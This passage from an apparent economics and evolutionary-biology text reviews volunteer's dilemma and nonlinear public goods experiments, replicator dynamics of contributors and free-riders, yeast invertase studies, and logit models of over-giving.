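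Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran the game in a laboratory with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each player received $1.00 if someone volunteered and $0.20 if no one did, and volunteering cost $0.20. The relevant ratio, of the cost to the gain from having a volunteer, was 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Each participant made 20 decisions, which left time to learn. People volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer, contrary to the prediction.

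Goeree and colleagues could explain both results with a model in which players usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Bland refitted the model to their data in *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma* and obtained nearly identical volunteer rates. The table compares these fitted rates with the equilibrium. Its last column gives the chance of failure if everyone volunteers at the fitted rate.

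| Group size | Volunteer rate in equilibrium | Fitted volunteer rate | Chance of no volunteer in equilibrium | Chance of no volunteer at the fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

In a group of 12, raising the volunteer rate from 12% to 20% cuts the chance of failure by two thirds. The equilibrium prediction for large groups is therefore fragile, because it requires that almost everyone declines to volunteer almost all the time. If only 5% of people volunteered in a group of 100, the group would fail less than 1% of the time. The fitted model treats all participants as alike, but they differed more than it allows. Large groups may therefore also have benefited from containing a few habitual volunteers.

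Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups, with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each played only once, in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros.

| Group size | Volunteered at a cost of 5 euros | Volunteered at a cost of 8 euros | Groups with a volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 20% | 67% (low cost), 41% (high cost) |
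| 15 | 20% | 11% | all |
| 39 | 23% | 23% | all |
| About 100 | 21% | 18% | all |

The volunteer rate did not fall steadily with group size, and the higher cost reduced it significantly only in groups of three. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. The two largest sizes provide little evidence about group success, because there was only one group of each size at each cost, but there were six groups of 15 at each cost. If players had followed the equilibrium, the chance of all six low-cost groups of 15 having a volunteer would have been about 2%, and the chance for all six high-cost groups would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

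The problem in the large groups was too many volunteers. About 22 of the 103 people in the largest low-cost group paid 5 euros each to provide something that one of them could have provided alone. This waste was small relative to the benefit, which went to everyone. When the cost was low, groups of 15 earned 93% of what they would have earned with exactly one volunteer, and when it was high, they earned 96%. In groups of three, many of which had no volunteer, the figures were 61% and 34%.

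Small groups do not always fit the equilibrium either. Holt ran the game in a class with a benefit of $25 and a cost of $5. In pairs, about 60% volunteered instead of the predicted 80%, and in groups of four about 40% did, as predicted. At those rates, a pair would have no volunteer about 16% of the time and a group of four about 13%, whereas the equilibrium predicts a rise from 4% to 12%. A student then lowered every payoff by $15, so a group without a volunteer lost money. The volunteer rate did not change, as the theory predicts, but this was a single classroom session in which nobody could really be made to pay a loss.

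### Who volunteers when costs differ?

When players have different costs, those with higher costs are, strangely, more likely to volunteer in the mixed equilibrium. In Diekmann's (1993) example, three bystanders watch someone drown and only one of them can swim, yet the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in. This happens because each player's probability of volunteering has to keep the *others* indifferent between volunteering and not. The lower a player's cost, the more likely the others must be to volunteer for that player to be indifferent.

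Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested this with 144 students. They used the same benefits as Goeree and colleagues and gave each player a cost of either $0.20 or $0.60. In the mixed equilibrium for a pair with one player of each type, the low-cost player volunteers 25% of the time and the high-cost player 75%. In sessions where players knew each other's costs, the actual rates were 92% and 16%.

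This is close to the pure equilibrium in which the low-cost player volunteers. Theory alone does not single out that equilibrium, because a high-cost player would also rather volunteer than have no one do so. The earlier game with Ann, who valued the good slightly more than the others, had only one equilibrium because players could give any amount. With a single yes-or-no contribution there are two, and the students mostly used the difference in costs to choose the cheaper one. The difference helped less in groups of six, where several players could have a low cost. Low-cost players who knew that at least one other member had a high cost volunteered 53% of the time.

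Time can also help a group find a volunteer, since people can wait to see whether someone else acts. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that benefited all of them. About 84% of the groups succeeded, more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. In about two thirds of the successful groups, the investment came in the last moments.

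## Why can contributors and free-riders coexist in evolving populations?

A population can settle on a mixture of contributors and free-riders even if none of its members can work out a best response. Evolutionary models assume that each individual is born as one type or the other. Individuals meet in randomly formed groups, play the game once, and leave more offspring the more they earn. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, apply the standard description of this process, the replicator equation, to public goods games:

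dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

Here x is the share of contributors in a very large population, dx/dt is its rate of change, and f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of contributors and free-riders. The share rises when contributors earn more than free-riders and falls when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) makes the change slow when either type is rare.

In the linear game, the difference f_C − f_D is b/n − c whatever the share, because a contributor's own return doesn't depend on the others. One type therefore always earns more, and the other dies out. In the earlier five-player example with diminishing returns (b = 8, c = 1, δ = 0.7), the difference is

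f_C − f_D = 1.6 × (1 − 0.3x)^4 − 1.

This is the same calculation used to find where players are indifferent in the mixed equilibrium, with the share of contributors replacing each player's probability of contributing. The result is again zero at 37%.

| Share of contributors | Average payoff of contributors | Average payoff of free-riders | Share of contributors then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 0.61 | rises |
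| 20% | 1.42 | 1.17 | rises |
| 37% | 2.00 | 2.00 | stays the same |
| 60% | 2.65 | 2.92 | falls |
| 90% | 3.27 | 3.82 | falls |

Contributors earn more than free-riders when they are rare and less when they are common, so the population returns to 37% contributors after a disturbance in either direction. The best outcome for its members would be for all to contribute and earn 3.44 each, but the population does not reach it.

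In the first two rows, contributors earn more than free-riders on average, even though free-riders do better in every mixed group. Hauert and McAvoy explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the overall average. When 10% of the population contributes, a free-rider lands in a group with no contributors 66% of the time and earns nothing there, while a contributor's group always has at least her own contribution.

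### Four possible outcomes

Hauert and colleagues show that the discount model has only four outcomes. The outcome depends on how the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c compares with the two earlier thresholds, n and n/δ^(n−1).

| Benefit-to-cost ratio b/c | Outcome | Corresponding game |
|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | Free-riders take over | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between them, with diminishing returns | Both types coexist | Snowdrift game |
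| Above both thresholds | Contributors take over | By-product mutualism |
| Between them, with increasing returns | Either type takes over, depending on the starting share | Stag hunt |

In by-product mutualism, individuals do better by contributing whatever the others do, whereas in a stag hunt they do better only if enough others contribute. Stag hunts cannot occur with diminishing returns, so the long-run outcome does not depend on the starting share of contributors, as long as both types are present.

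Group size can determine whether contributors take over, coexist with free-riders or die out. With b = 8, c = 1 and δ = 0.7, contributors take over in groups of two or three. Their share settles at 69% in groups of four, 37% in groups of five, 19% in groups of six and 7% in groups of seven, and they die out in groups of eight or more. Contributors do worse in larger groups partly because the pool is divided among more members. If the first contribution were worth 1.6 to each member at every group size, contributors would never die out. Their share would still fall, to 17% in groups of ten and 8% in groups of twenty, but the average number of contributors per group would fall only slightly, from 1.85 in groups of five to 1.70 in groups of ten and 1.63 in groups of twenty.

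Contributors and free-riders can coexist even if the discount factor isn't constant. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, describe an earlier proof by Motro (1991) that covers any concave benefit. If contributing costs less than the first contributor adds to her own benefit but more than the last one adds, a mixture is the only stable outcome. The mixture is stable without repeated meetings, punishment or family ties, which biologists often use to explain why free-riders don't take over.

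Treating a nonlinear game as a linear one can therefore lead researchers to look for an explanation that isn't needed. Khan (2024), in *The Limits of Our Explanation*, suggests this may have happened with *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium that hunts in groups. Biologists cannot adequately explain how its group hunting survives free-riders, possibly because they have wrongly modelled the hunt as a linear public goods game.

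### S-shaped benefits and the minimum starting share

When the benefit is S-shaped, the first few contributions add little, so a rare contributor no longer has an advantage. This effect is easy to calculate in a threshold game, which is the limiting case of an S-shaped benefit and, according to *Threshold game and selection*, gives qualitatively the same results.

Suppose a group of five needs two contributors to provide a good worth 5 to each member, and contributing costs 1. A member's contribution makes a difference only if exactly one of the other four contributes, so the member gains on average by contributing when the chance of this is above 20%. The chance is 4% when 1% of the population contributes, because usually none of the other four does. It is 42% when a quarter of the population contributes, and 3% when 80% does, because usually at least two of the other four already contribute.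 The chance rises above 20% when the share of contributors reaches 6% and falls below 20% when the share passes 55%.

A population that starts with more than 6% contributors therefore moves to a stable mixture with 55% contributors, while one that starts with fewer loses them all. Exactly 6% is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because any small deviation grows. With a threshold of one contributor, there is no minimum starting share that contributors must exceed to persist.

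Archetti (2014), in *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*, finds that a steeper rise in the middle of the benefit curve lets contributors and free-riders coexist at higher contribution costs. But it also narrows the range of starting shares of contributors that lead to coexistence, so random fluctuations are more likely to wipe them out.

In *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*, Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019) estimated both resting points for pancreatic cancer cells. They used earlier measurements of how the share of cells producing the growth factor IGF-II changed over four days in mixed cultures. In a medium with 5% serum, which supplies nutrients, the fitted model has an unstable point near 24% producers and a stable one near 78%. Both disappeared at higher serum concentrations.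 The exact figures are uncertain because nobody had measured how many neighbours a producer cell benefits, so Kimmel and colleagues tried every number from 4 to 40.

### Sugar as a public good among yeast cells

The best-known laboratory test of coexistence uses the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. The yeast grows best on the simple sugars glucose and fructose, but it can also live on sucrose by making an enzyme, invertase, that splits sucrose into those two. The splitting takes place near the cell wall, and a producer captures only about 1% of the simple sugar it releases. The rest drifts to nearby cells. The released sugar is the public good, and the contribution is making the enzyme, which uses some of the producer's resources.

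Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) created strains that cannot make the enzyme invertase and grew them together with producers. Benjamin Allen and Martin Nowak report in *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* that in most cases the two converged to an equilibrium in which both survived. According to *Games microbes play*, a summary of a talk on the experiment, this happened even in well-mixed cultures because the rarer strain outgrew the more common one, and a simple model with nonlinear benefits explains the result. However, the producers contributed conditionally, since glucose switches off their invertase production, and so they made the enzyme mainly when free-riders were around.

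Coexistence depends on the 1% of the sugar that producers capture. In a culture of millions of cells, an equal split would return almost nothing to a producer, whereas a player in the five-player game gets back a fifth of what she adds. With diminishing returns, this private share adds more to growth when sugar is scarce. In an invented example, growth rises with the square root of the sugar a cell receives, and making invertase reduces a producer's growth by 1.2% of the growth rate in a producers-only culture. When 1% of cells are producers, the private sugar adds 4.2% of that rate to a producer's growth, much more than making invertase takes away. When half are producers, it adds only 0.7%. The two strains grow equally fast when about 17% of cells are producers. If growth rose in proportion to sugar, the private share would always add 1%, less than the 1.2% lost to making invertase, and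 producers would die out.

*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* uses the same 1% to question whether the experiment concerns cooperation. Producers that are rare in a sucrose-only medium grow faster than non-producers would under identical conditions, so their survival may be an ordinary case of two strains with different abilities. This is a fair objection to treating the sugar as a pure public good, but a private advantage of constant size would let one strain displace the other. Coexistence therefore still requires the advantage to shrink as producers become common.

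MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, measured the disadvantage and the benefit of producing invertase separately. To measure the disadvantage, they grew both strains for 24 hours on limited glucose without sucrose, where producers make invertase but gain nothing from it. Non-producers had a 4% advantage. This figure depends on the conditions, and *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* reported only 0.35%. MacLean and colleagues measured the benefit on sucrose plates, where pure populations of producers reached 0.56 doublings per hour and pure populations of non-producers reached 0.46.

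MacLean and colleagues then grew mixtures with different starting shares and used DNA measurements to count how often each strain had doubled. The higher the starting share of producers, the worse they did relative to non-producers. MacLean and colleagues fitted a curve to these results and estimated that the two strains would do equally well at about 38% producers when the cells were well mixed on the plate, and at about 46% when each strain grew in its own patches. The 38% is close to the 37% of the five-player example only by coincidence. The experiment ended when the sugar ran out, so the 38% and 46% are estimates of where the mixtures would settle.

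It is doubtful that wild yeast populations contain such mixtures. MacLean and colleagues estimated that about 10% of strains make no invertase, but Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, tested 110 strains from natural habitats and found that every one made the enzyme. The laboratory results show that free-riders can persist alongside producers, but not that they commonly do so in the wild.

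### Mixtures that outgrow pure contributors

MacLean and colleagues also found that, once the sugar had run out, plates that had started with both strains held more cells than plates that had started with producers alone. In most models of cooperation, a population does best without free-riders. Diminishing returns can make full contribution worse than partial contribution, as in the running example, where the four players do best by giving 64 of their 80 tokens. The yeast result has a different cause, because additional producers reduced the total yield rather than adding little to it.

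By changing one feature at a time in a detailed model of yeast metabolism, MacLean and colleagues identified three conditions for this result:

- Cells use sugar less efficiently when they have a lot of it. A population of producers releases its glucose in a short burst and wastes much of it, while a few non-producers make the supply lower and longer-lasting.
- Invertase is costly, and producers do not match their output to the remaining sucrose. They respond to glucose levels instead, and so keep making the enzyme after the sucrose has gone.
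- The population has spatial structure, so that cells differ in how much of the sugar they receive.

Experiments supported two of these conditions. Pure producers did best at a very low sucrose concentration, where the loss of efficiency is weak or absent. The advantage of mixtures also disappeared in vigorously shaken flasks. Only the model supports the condition about matching output to sucrose.

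Selection leaves the population at the mix where the two strains grow equally fast, but a different mix would give a higher yield. The model still predicts that the population does better there than with producers alone.

### Neighbours, changing conditions and small populations

The replicator equation assumes that every individual is equally likely to meet every other. Archetti dropped this assumption in a simulation of 900 cells on a grid, in which each cell benefited from producers within a certain distance. Producers and non-producers often coexisted when benefits were S-shaped, but with strictly diminishing returns they coexisted only under very restrictive conditions.

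A cell at the border between a cluster of producers and a cluster of free-riders has about as many producers as free-riders within range, whatever their shares in the whole population. If free-riders do better at that local mix, they advance, and the mix at the new border is the same as before. Producers therefore lose the advantage of being rare that protected them in the well-mixed population.

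Experiments with yeast suggest the opposite. *Games microbes play* reports that spatial structure always helped producers, and MacLean and colleagues found a modest benefit. This is likely because clustered producers capture more of one another's sugar. The effect of structure thus depends on how far the good spreads, and neither result holds for every population.

Real populations also contain groups of different sizes. Llabrés and colleagues (2026) show that if returns diminish in groups of both sizes, mixing two sizes only shifts the thresholds. If returns diminish in one size and increase in the other, the population can reach either a stable mixture or full contribution, depending on the starting share of contributors. In *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), contributors change the returns, which are more likely to diminish when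 contributors are common and to increase when they are rare. The population can then settle on a mixture or cycle indefinitely.

When population size can change, diminishing returns can make coexistence harder. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas*, Gokhale and Hauert (2016) let a population shrink when its members earn too little, which also makes the groups smaller. Smaller groups favour contributors, so both types can survive even in the linear game. With diminishing returns, both types need a higher return on contributions to survive. A population of only free-riders goes extinct, whereas in the constant-size model it survives but earns nothing.

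Gokhale and Hauert also alternated between periods of diminishing and increasing returns. The population survived from many starting points when the periods were short, but always went extinct when they were long. An experiment by Sanchez and Gore suggests that mixed populations of yeast are similarly vulnerable to changing conditions. Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* reports that when they suddenly made conditions harsher, all the populations of pure producers survived but only one of six mixed populations did.

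In a small population, chance can eliminate either type. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which payoffs only weakly influence who spreads, and new types appear so rarely that the population nearly always consists of a single type. Over the long run, contributors are more common than free-riders only if the pool in a group of contributors is worth more than n(N − 1)/(N − n) times what they contributed, where N is the population size. The rest of the benefit curve does not affect which type is more common.

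In a population of 100 playing the five-player game, contributors are more common than free-riders in the long run only if five contributors produce a pool worth more than 5.2 times what they paid in. The pool is worth only 4.4 times as much, so free-riders are more common, even though the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture. At the selection strength of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues use in their simulations, the long-run average share of contributors is 46%, which combines periods when nearly everyone contributes with periods when almost no one does. The result does not extend to large populations with stronger selection, because the time before one type disappears from a stable mixture grows exponentially with population size.

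### From inherited types to people who choose

People do not inherit a fixed decision to contribute, but they may copy others who are doing well. Hauert and McAvoy show that such copying leads to the replicator equation, or a variant of it, if individuals compare payoffs with others from the whole population and tend to copy those who earn more. The five-player population would then also settle at 37%.

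Coexistence depends on whom people copy. If people compared themselves only with members of their own group, they would copy the free-riders, who always earn more than the contributors in that group, until nobody contributed. Contributors can spread by imitation only if people also see groups that did badly because nobody contributed.

People can also consider what they would gain by switching. If players in a fixed group of five do so one at a time, they reach the pure equilibrium with two contributors. This 40% share is close to the evolutionary one, so a similar share of contributors in an experiment could result from either imitation or deliberate choice.

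The share of a population that contributes is not enough to tell whether individuals differ. Archetti and Scheuring point out that the stable share in Motro's analysis can describe a population in which everyone contributes some of the time, or one in which some always contribute and others never do. To tell these apart, researchers need to follow the same people over several decisions.

Few human studies have been designed to look for such mixtures. *Why humans might help strangers* notes that most theory and experiments on human cooperation assume linear benefits. It argues that other payoffs, such as those of the snowdrift game, can sustain helping between strangers who never meet again.

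Coexistence also depends on contributions being all or nothing. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, found that when contributions can take any size, contributors and free-riders often merge into a single type that gives an intermediate amount. This happens in the running example, where each person has 20 tokens. If everyone gives 4 tokens, anyone who gives more or less earns less than the rest. If everyone gives some other amount, those who give slightly closer to 4 spread. Evolution therefore selects equal sharing from the many equilibria of that game. Most laboratory experiments also let people choose how much to give, so this model would not explain a split between participants who give everything and participants who give nothing.

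## How much do people contribute in experiments?

Self-interested players give nothing in the linear game, but people in experiments usually start by giving about half of what they have. Menietti and colleagues describe an experiment by Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund in which 40 people played 11 rounds in groups of four, with new groups formed at random after each round. Everyone had $8 in each round. The experimenters doubled the money in the pot and divided it equally, so the marginal return was 0.5. The average gift began close to $4 and declined, but stayed above zero. The share of people who gave nothing rose from 20% in the first round to 70% in the last, and the median gift reached zero by round 9.

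Some contributions usually persist even in longer experiments. In their review of the experiments, *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2008), Laury and Holt note that people still contribute after as many as 60 rounds.

People also respond to changes that would not change what a self-interested player gives. In *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) report that people typically give more when the marginal return is higher, even if it is still below 1. When returns diminish, people who respond this way would give less if the pot already held more. This response may take experience to develop, however. In *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023) asked university students and people recruited online through Prolific to decide only once in a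 linear game, and found that giving did not change with the marginal return.

### Why researchers moved the equilibrium away from zero

A positive contribution in the linear game is hard to interpret. Nobody can give less than zero, so anyone who misunderstands the rules or miscalculates gives too much. Menietti and colleagues point out that every token given also raises the group's payoff, which makes these mistakes look like generosity.

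If the equilibrium lies between giving nothing and giving everything, people can also give too little. In the running example, the equilibrium with equal gifts is 4 tokens each. If one player gives only 1 token while the others give 4, she loses 0.07 tokens and each of the others loses about 3. Neither selfishness nor generosity would lead her to do this, so researchers can count such a gift as a mistake. An average gift well above 4 is then harder to attribute to carelessness. Careless choices could still raise the average, though, because there are sixteen possible gifts above 4 and only four below it.

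### Experiments with a concave benefit

Isaac and Walker (1998) gave each player an endowment of 62 tokens. They changed the numbers in their quadratic formula to place the equal-gift equilibrium at 12, 31 or 50 tokens (19.4%, 50% or about 80% of the endowment). In Anderson and colleagues' plot of the results, average gifts lay between 12 and 31 tokens when the equilibrium was 12, close to 31 when it was 31, and between 31 and 50 when it was 50.

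According to Menietti and colleagues, people gave exactly the equilibrium amount in only 12%, 14% and 20% of choices respectively, though someone choosing at random among the 63 possible gifts would do so less than 2% of the time. With a concave benefit, the equal-gift amount is also the best choice only for a player who expects the others' gifts to add up to their equilibrium total.

When the equilibrium is low, the other players usually give more than their equilibrium share, so a player's giving exceeds her best response by more than it exceeds the equilibrium. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good with Diminishing Marginal Returns*, Laury, Walker and Williams (1999) tested a game in which five players had 125 tokens each and the equilibrium total was 100 tokens, or 20 each. Players gave 43 on average, according to Anderson and colleagues' summary of the results. If a player's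 four partners each gave 43, the pot already held 172 tokens, well past the point at which a self-interested person stops giving. Her best response was then to give nothing, as in the linear game, so the average gift was 43 tokens above the best response, compared with 23 above the equilibrium.

Doubling the group to ten players left the equilibrium total at 100 and halved the equilibrium gift to 10. The actual average gift fell from 43 to 31, while the group's total rose from 217 to 306. The five additional players gave about 153 tokens, and the other five gave about 64 fewer than a group of five gave. People therefore gave less when there were more contributors, as the theory of strategic substitutes predicts, but this offset only about two fifths of the additional players' gifts, whereas in equilibrium it would offset all of them. This fits Guttman's evidence that larger groups might provide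 more of such a good, although the experiment compared only two group sizes.

Group size can have a different effect if the benefit stops growing. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* describes an experiment in which the benefit increased in proportion to the number of contributors up to a limit and then stayed flat. Adding members therefore raised the benefit of full cooperation only until the group was large enough to reach the limit. Groups of intermediate size cooperated more than smaller and larger ones.

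Sefton and Steinberg (1996), in *Reward structures in public good experiments*, compared a concave benefit with a rising cost of giving. Participants played ten rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. They gave exactly the equilibrium amount, a quarter of the endowment, in 12% of decisions with the concave benefit and 18% with the rising cost.

Players need to guess what the others will give only when the benefit is concave, so comparing that design with the rising-cost design tests whether people give too much because they cannot coordinate. If that were the main reason, most of the excess should have disappeared under the rising cost. It did not, and Sefton and Steinberg conclude that coordination problems and confusion about the Nash equilibrium explain at most a small part of the excess.

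### Pairs with a full table of payoffs

*Isolating and identifying motivations* (Kumakawa, Saijo and Yamato, 2015) reports an experiment with pairs in which giving stayed much closer to the equilibrium. In it, 160 students at Osaka University played 19 rounds, with a new partner each round. Each player had 24 tokens per round, and a token kept was always worth 220 points. The first token put in the pot was worth 254 points to each player, the eighth 223 and the ninth 217. Self-interested players therefore stop at a total of eight, or four each on average. The efficient total was 32, or 16 each.

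Kumakawa and colleagues showed these payoffs in two ways. Half the participants received the kind of table that most earlier experimenters had used, which lists what the pot pays at each total. These players had to add the value of the tokens they kept. The others received a grid showing their final payoff for every combination of their gift and their partner's. The payoffs were identical, but only the players with the simpler table gave significantly more than four tokens on average. The difference was greatest in the first ten rounds.

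Even with the simpler table, about four fifths of gifts were between 0 and 8 tokens, and the average was below half the endowment. With the full grid, 88% of gifts fell in this range when players knew that their partner had the same payoffs, and 95% when they did not. A few of the informed players repeatedly gave 16, the efficient amount, but both partners gave 16 in the same round only three times.

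Andreoni (1993) and Chan and colleagues had also shown players a grid of every combination of gifts, and their results were also close to the equilibrium. But when Van Dijk and colleagues used such a grid with pairs who stayed together, people gave more than the equilibrium amount until a sharp drop in the final round. A full grid therefore does not always prevent excess giving, at least among people who expect to play together again.

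Laury and colleagues found that explanations also affect contributions in larger groups. These groups gave more than the equilibrium amount whether their members had small or large endowments, but they gave significantly less when detailed instructions described how the benefit declined. Experiments with the usual summary instructions may therefore overstate how much people would give if they understood that the good had diminishing returns.

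### Experiments with rising costs

Some of the most cited evidence on interior equilibria comes from games in which the public good does not have diminishing returns. Keser (2000), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Experiments*, describes her 1996 experiment with 48 students at the University of Amsterdam. They played 25 rounds in fixed groups of four, and each player had 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed to the public good earned every group member 15 points. The first token a player kept earned that player 40 points, the second 38, and so on down to 2 for the last.

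The thirteenth token a player kept earned them 16 points, more than they would get from contributing it, but the fourteenth earned only 14, which was less. A self-interested player would therefore keep 13 tokens and contribute 7, whatever the others did. Each token contributed earned the group 60 points, more than any token earned when kept, so it was efficient for each player to contribute all 20.

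The average gift was above 7 in every round and in each of the 12 groups. Anderson and colleagues give the average for the last five rounds as 8.9, which is 27% more than the dominant strategy. Keser considers the excess smaller than in typical linear experiments. Players chose exactly 7 tokens in 27% of decisions. The penalty for missing it was small: if the other three gave 7 each, a player who gave 10 earned 775 points instead of 784. Smooth payoff curves, whether for benefits or for costs, are always nearly flat around the best choice, which helps to explain why so few people make it. (Experimenters have also replaced the smooth curve with a few straight segments, and people then choose the equilibrium much more often.)

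Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2001), in *Strength of the Social Dilemma in a Public Goods Experiment*, repeated Keser's design with the dominant strategy set at 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% of the endowment. Average contributions rose with the equilibrium but were significantly above it only at the lower level. The share of choices exactly at the equilibrium rose from 17% to 40%.

### The average lies between the equilibrium and half

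The table gives all gifts as a percentage of the endowment.

| Experiment | Set-up | Predicted average gift | Actual average gift | Choices exactly at the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear game** | | | | |
| Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund | New groups of 4 each round, 11 rounds | 0% | Starts near 50%, then falls | 42% |
| **Concave benefit** | | | | |
| Isaac and Walker, low equilibrium | 62 tokens, 10 rounds | 19% | Between 19% and 50% | 12% |
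| Isaac and Walker, middle equilibrium | Same | 50% | About 50% | 14% |
| Isaac and Walker, high equilibrium | Same | 80% | Between 50% and 80% | 20% |
| Laury and colleagues | Groups of 5 | 16% | 34% | – |
| Laury and colleagues | Groups of 10 | 8% | 25% | – |
| Sefton and Steinberg | New groups of 4 each round, 10 rounds | 25% | About 50% | 12% |
| Kumakawa and colleagues | New pairs each round, 19 rounds | 17% | Near 17% with the full grid, higher with the simpler table | – |
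| **Rising cost of giving** | | | | |
| Sefton and Steinberg | New groups of 4 each round, 10 rounds | 25% | About 50% | 18% |
| Keser | Fixed groups of 4, 25 rounds | 35% | 45% in the last five rounds | 27% |
| Willinger and Ziegelmeyer | Keser's design | 35%, 50%, 65%, 80% | Significantly above the prediction only at the lower level | 17%, 24%, 30%, 40% |

Laury and Holt's review, as summarized by Menietti and colleagues, finds that people give about half their endowment on average, whether the predicted equilibrium gift is 20%, 25%, 35% or 50% of it. They give more than twice the predicted amount when the equilibrium is low and about the predicted amount when it is in the middle.

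"Around half" is too high for several of the experiments in the table. The groups in Laury and colleagues' experiment gave a quarter to a third of their tokens, and the pairs in Osaka who saw the full grid gave less. Anderson and colleagues more cautiously put the average somewhere between the equilibrium and half the endowment. That description allows for some response to incentives, which Willinger and Ziegelmeyer also found.

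When the equilibrium is high, people give too little. Isaac and Walker set it at 50 of the 62 tokens, and players gave less than that on average, although giving more would have benefited both themselves and their group. People also keep some of their tokens in linear games with a marginal return above 1, where there is no dilemma because giving everything is best for both the individual and the group.

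Kumakawa and colleagues note that players in Isaac and Walker's games exceeded the low equilibrium by significantly more than they fell short of the high one. Both equilibria were 19 tokens from the middle of the range, so players had as much room to give too much in one game as too little in the other. A general tendency to drift towards the middle would have produced deviations of equal size, so something else must also have raised giving.

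### Do diminishing returns raise giving above the linear game?

People often give more in games with a concave benefit than in linear games, but mainly because giving something is then in their own interest. In the closest to a direct comparison, Anderson and colleagues compared Isaac and Walker's data from concave games with results from a linear game with the same 62-token endowment. Over ten rounds, average gifts fell from just under 31 tokens towards zero in the linear game but stayed above 12 in the concave game with the low equilibrium.

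The prediction had also risen from 0 to 12, so the higher giving in later rounds does not show that people became more generous. In the early rounds, people gave nearly 31 tokens more than the equilibrium in the linear game and at most 19 more in the concave one, so diminishing returns reduced the initial excess. The difference could be smaller or disappear if contributions were compared with the best response instead, because a self-interested player with generous partners would give little or nothing in either game.

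The same amount of giving does more for a group when returns diminish, since the first tokens are the most valuable. If the four players in the running example each gave half their tokens, the total would be 40 and each would earn 47.5, three quarters of the way from the 34 they earn in equilibrium to the 52 they could earn at best. In the linear version, giving half would bring them only halfway from 20 to 40. Laury and colleagues' groups of five gave an average total of 217 tokens, little more than a third of the way from the equilibrium of 100 to the efficient total of about 420, but a group that gave 217 in every round would have obtained about 60% of the possible gain over equilibrium.

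Newer experiments have done little to settle the question because behavioural research still focuses overwhelmingly on linear games, as Hauert and McAvoy observed in 2024. In one registered experiment, *Non-Linear Public Goods Games*, however, participants state in the tenth round what they expect others to contribute and receive a small payment for accurate answers. Researchers need these expectations to tell whether someone who gives a lot to a good with diminishing returns is being generous or expects the others to give little.

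None of the experiments in the table isolates the effect of diminishing returns by keeping everything else the same. Doing so is difficult because a change in the shape of the benefit usually moves the equilibrium, the efficient total or both. It is possible, though. Four players with 20 tokens each could play the linear game with a benefit of 0.5G and another game with the benefit

v(G) = 0.75G − G²/320.

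In the second, concave game, the marginal return starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.25 when the pot holds all 80 tokens. The marginal return is always below 1 in both games, so giving nothing is a dominant strategy. Giving everything is best for the group in both, and each player earns 20 if nobody gives and 40 if everybody gives everything. The games differ only in the benefits between these extremes. For example, a total of 40 tokens brings each player a benefit of 25 in the concave game and 20 in the linear one. If people gave more in one game than in the other, only the shape of the benefit could explain it.

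## Is giving above the equilibrium generosity or error?

When the equilibrium is low, most groups give more than self-interested players would, as the table of earlier experiments shows. Some players may give more on purpose because they want the rest of the group to do well. Others may have misread the payoffs or chosen carelessly. The difference matters for predicting what people will do elsewhere, because practice and clear explanations should reduce mistakes but not generosity.

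### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Anderson and colleagues assume that people make cheap mistakes often and expensive ones rarely. In their model, the probability that a player gives x tokens is proportional to

exp(expected payoff from giving x / μ),

where μ is the player's tendency to make errors. If μ is 1, a gift that earns one token less than the best one is 37% as likely as the best one, and a gift that earns three tokens less is only 5% as likely. Players with a μ close to zero nearly always make the best choice, and players with a very large μ choose at random. "Error" here covers confusion and miscalculation, but also any private reason for giving that the experimenter can't see.

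A player's expected payoff depends on what the others give, and the others make mistakes too. Players in the model allow for these mistakes, and on average they are right about how much the others give. Anderson and colleagues call the result a logit equilibrium.

Suppose that in the running example each of the other three players gives m tokens on average. A self-interested player would then do best to bring the total up to 16 by giving 16 − 3m. Her expected payoff falls with the square of the distance from that amount, so

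probability of giving x ∝ exp(−(x − (16 − 3m))² / 128μ).

This is a normal distribution centred at 16 − 3m with variance 64μ. It is cut off at 0 and 20 because nobody can give less than nothing or more than they have.

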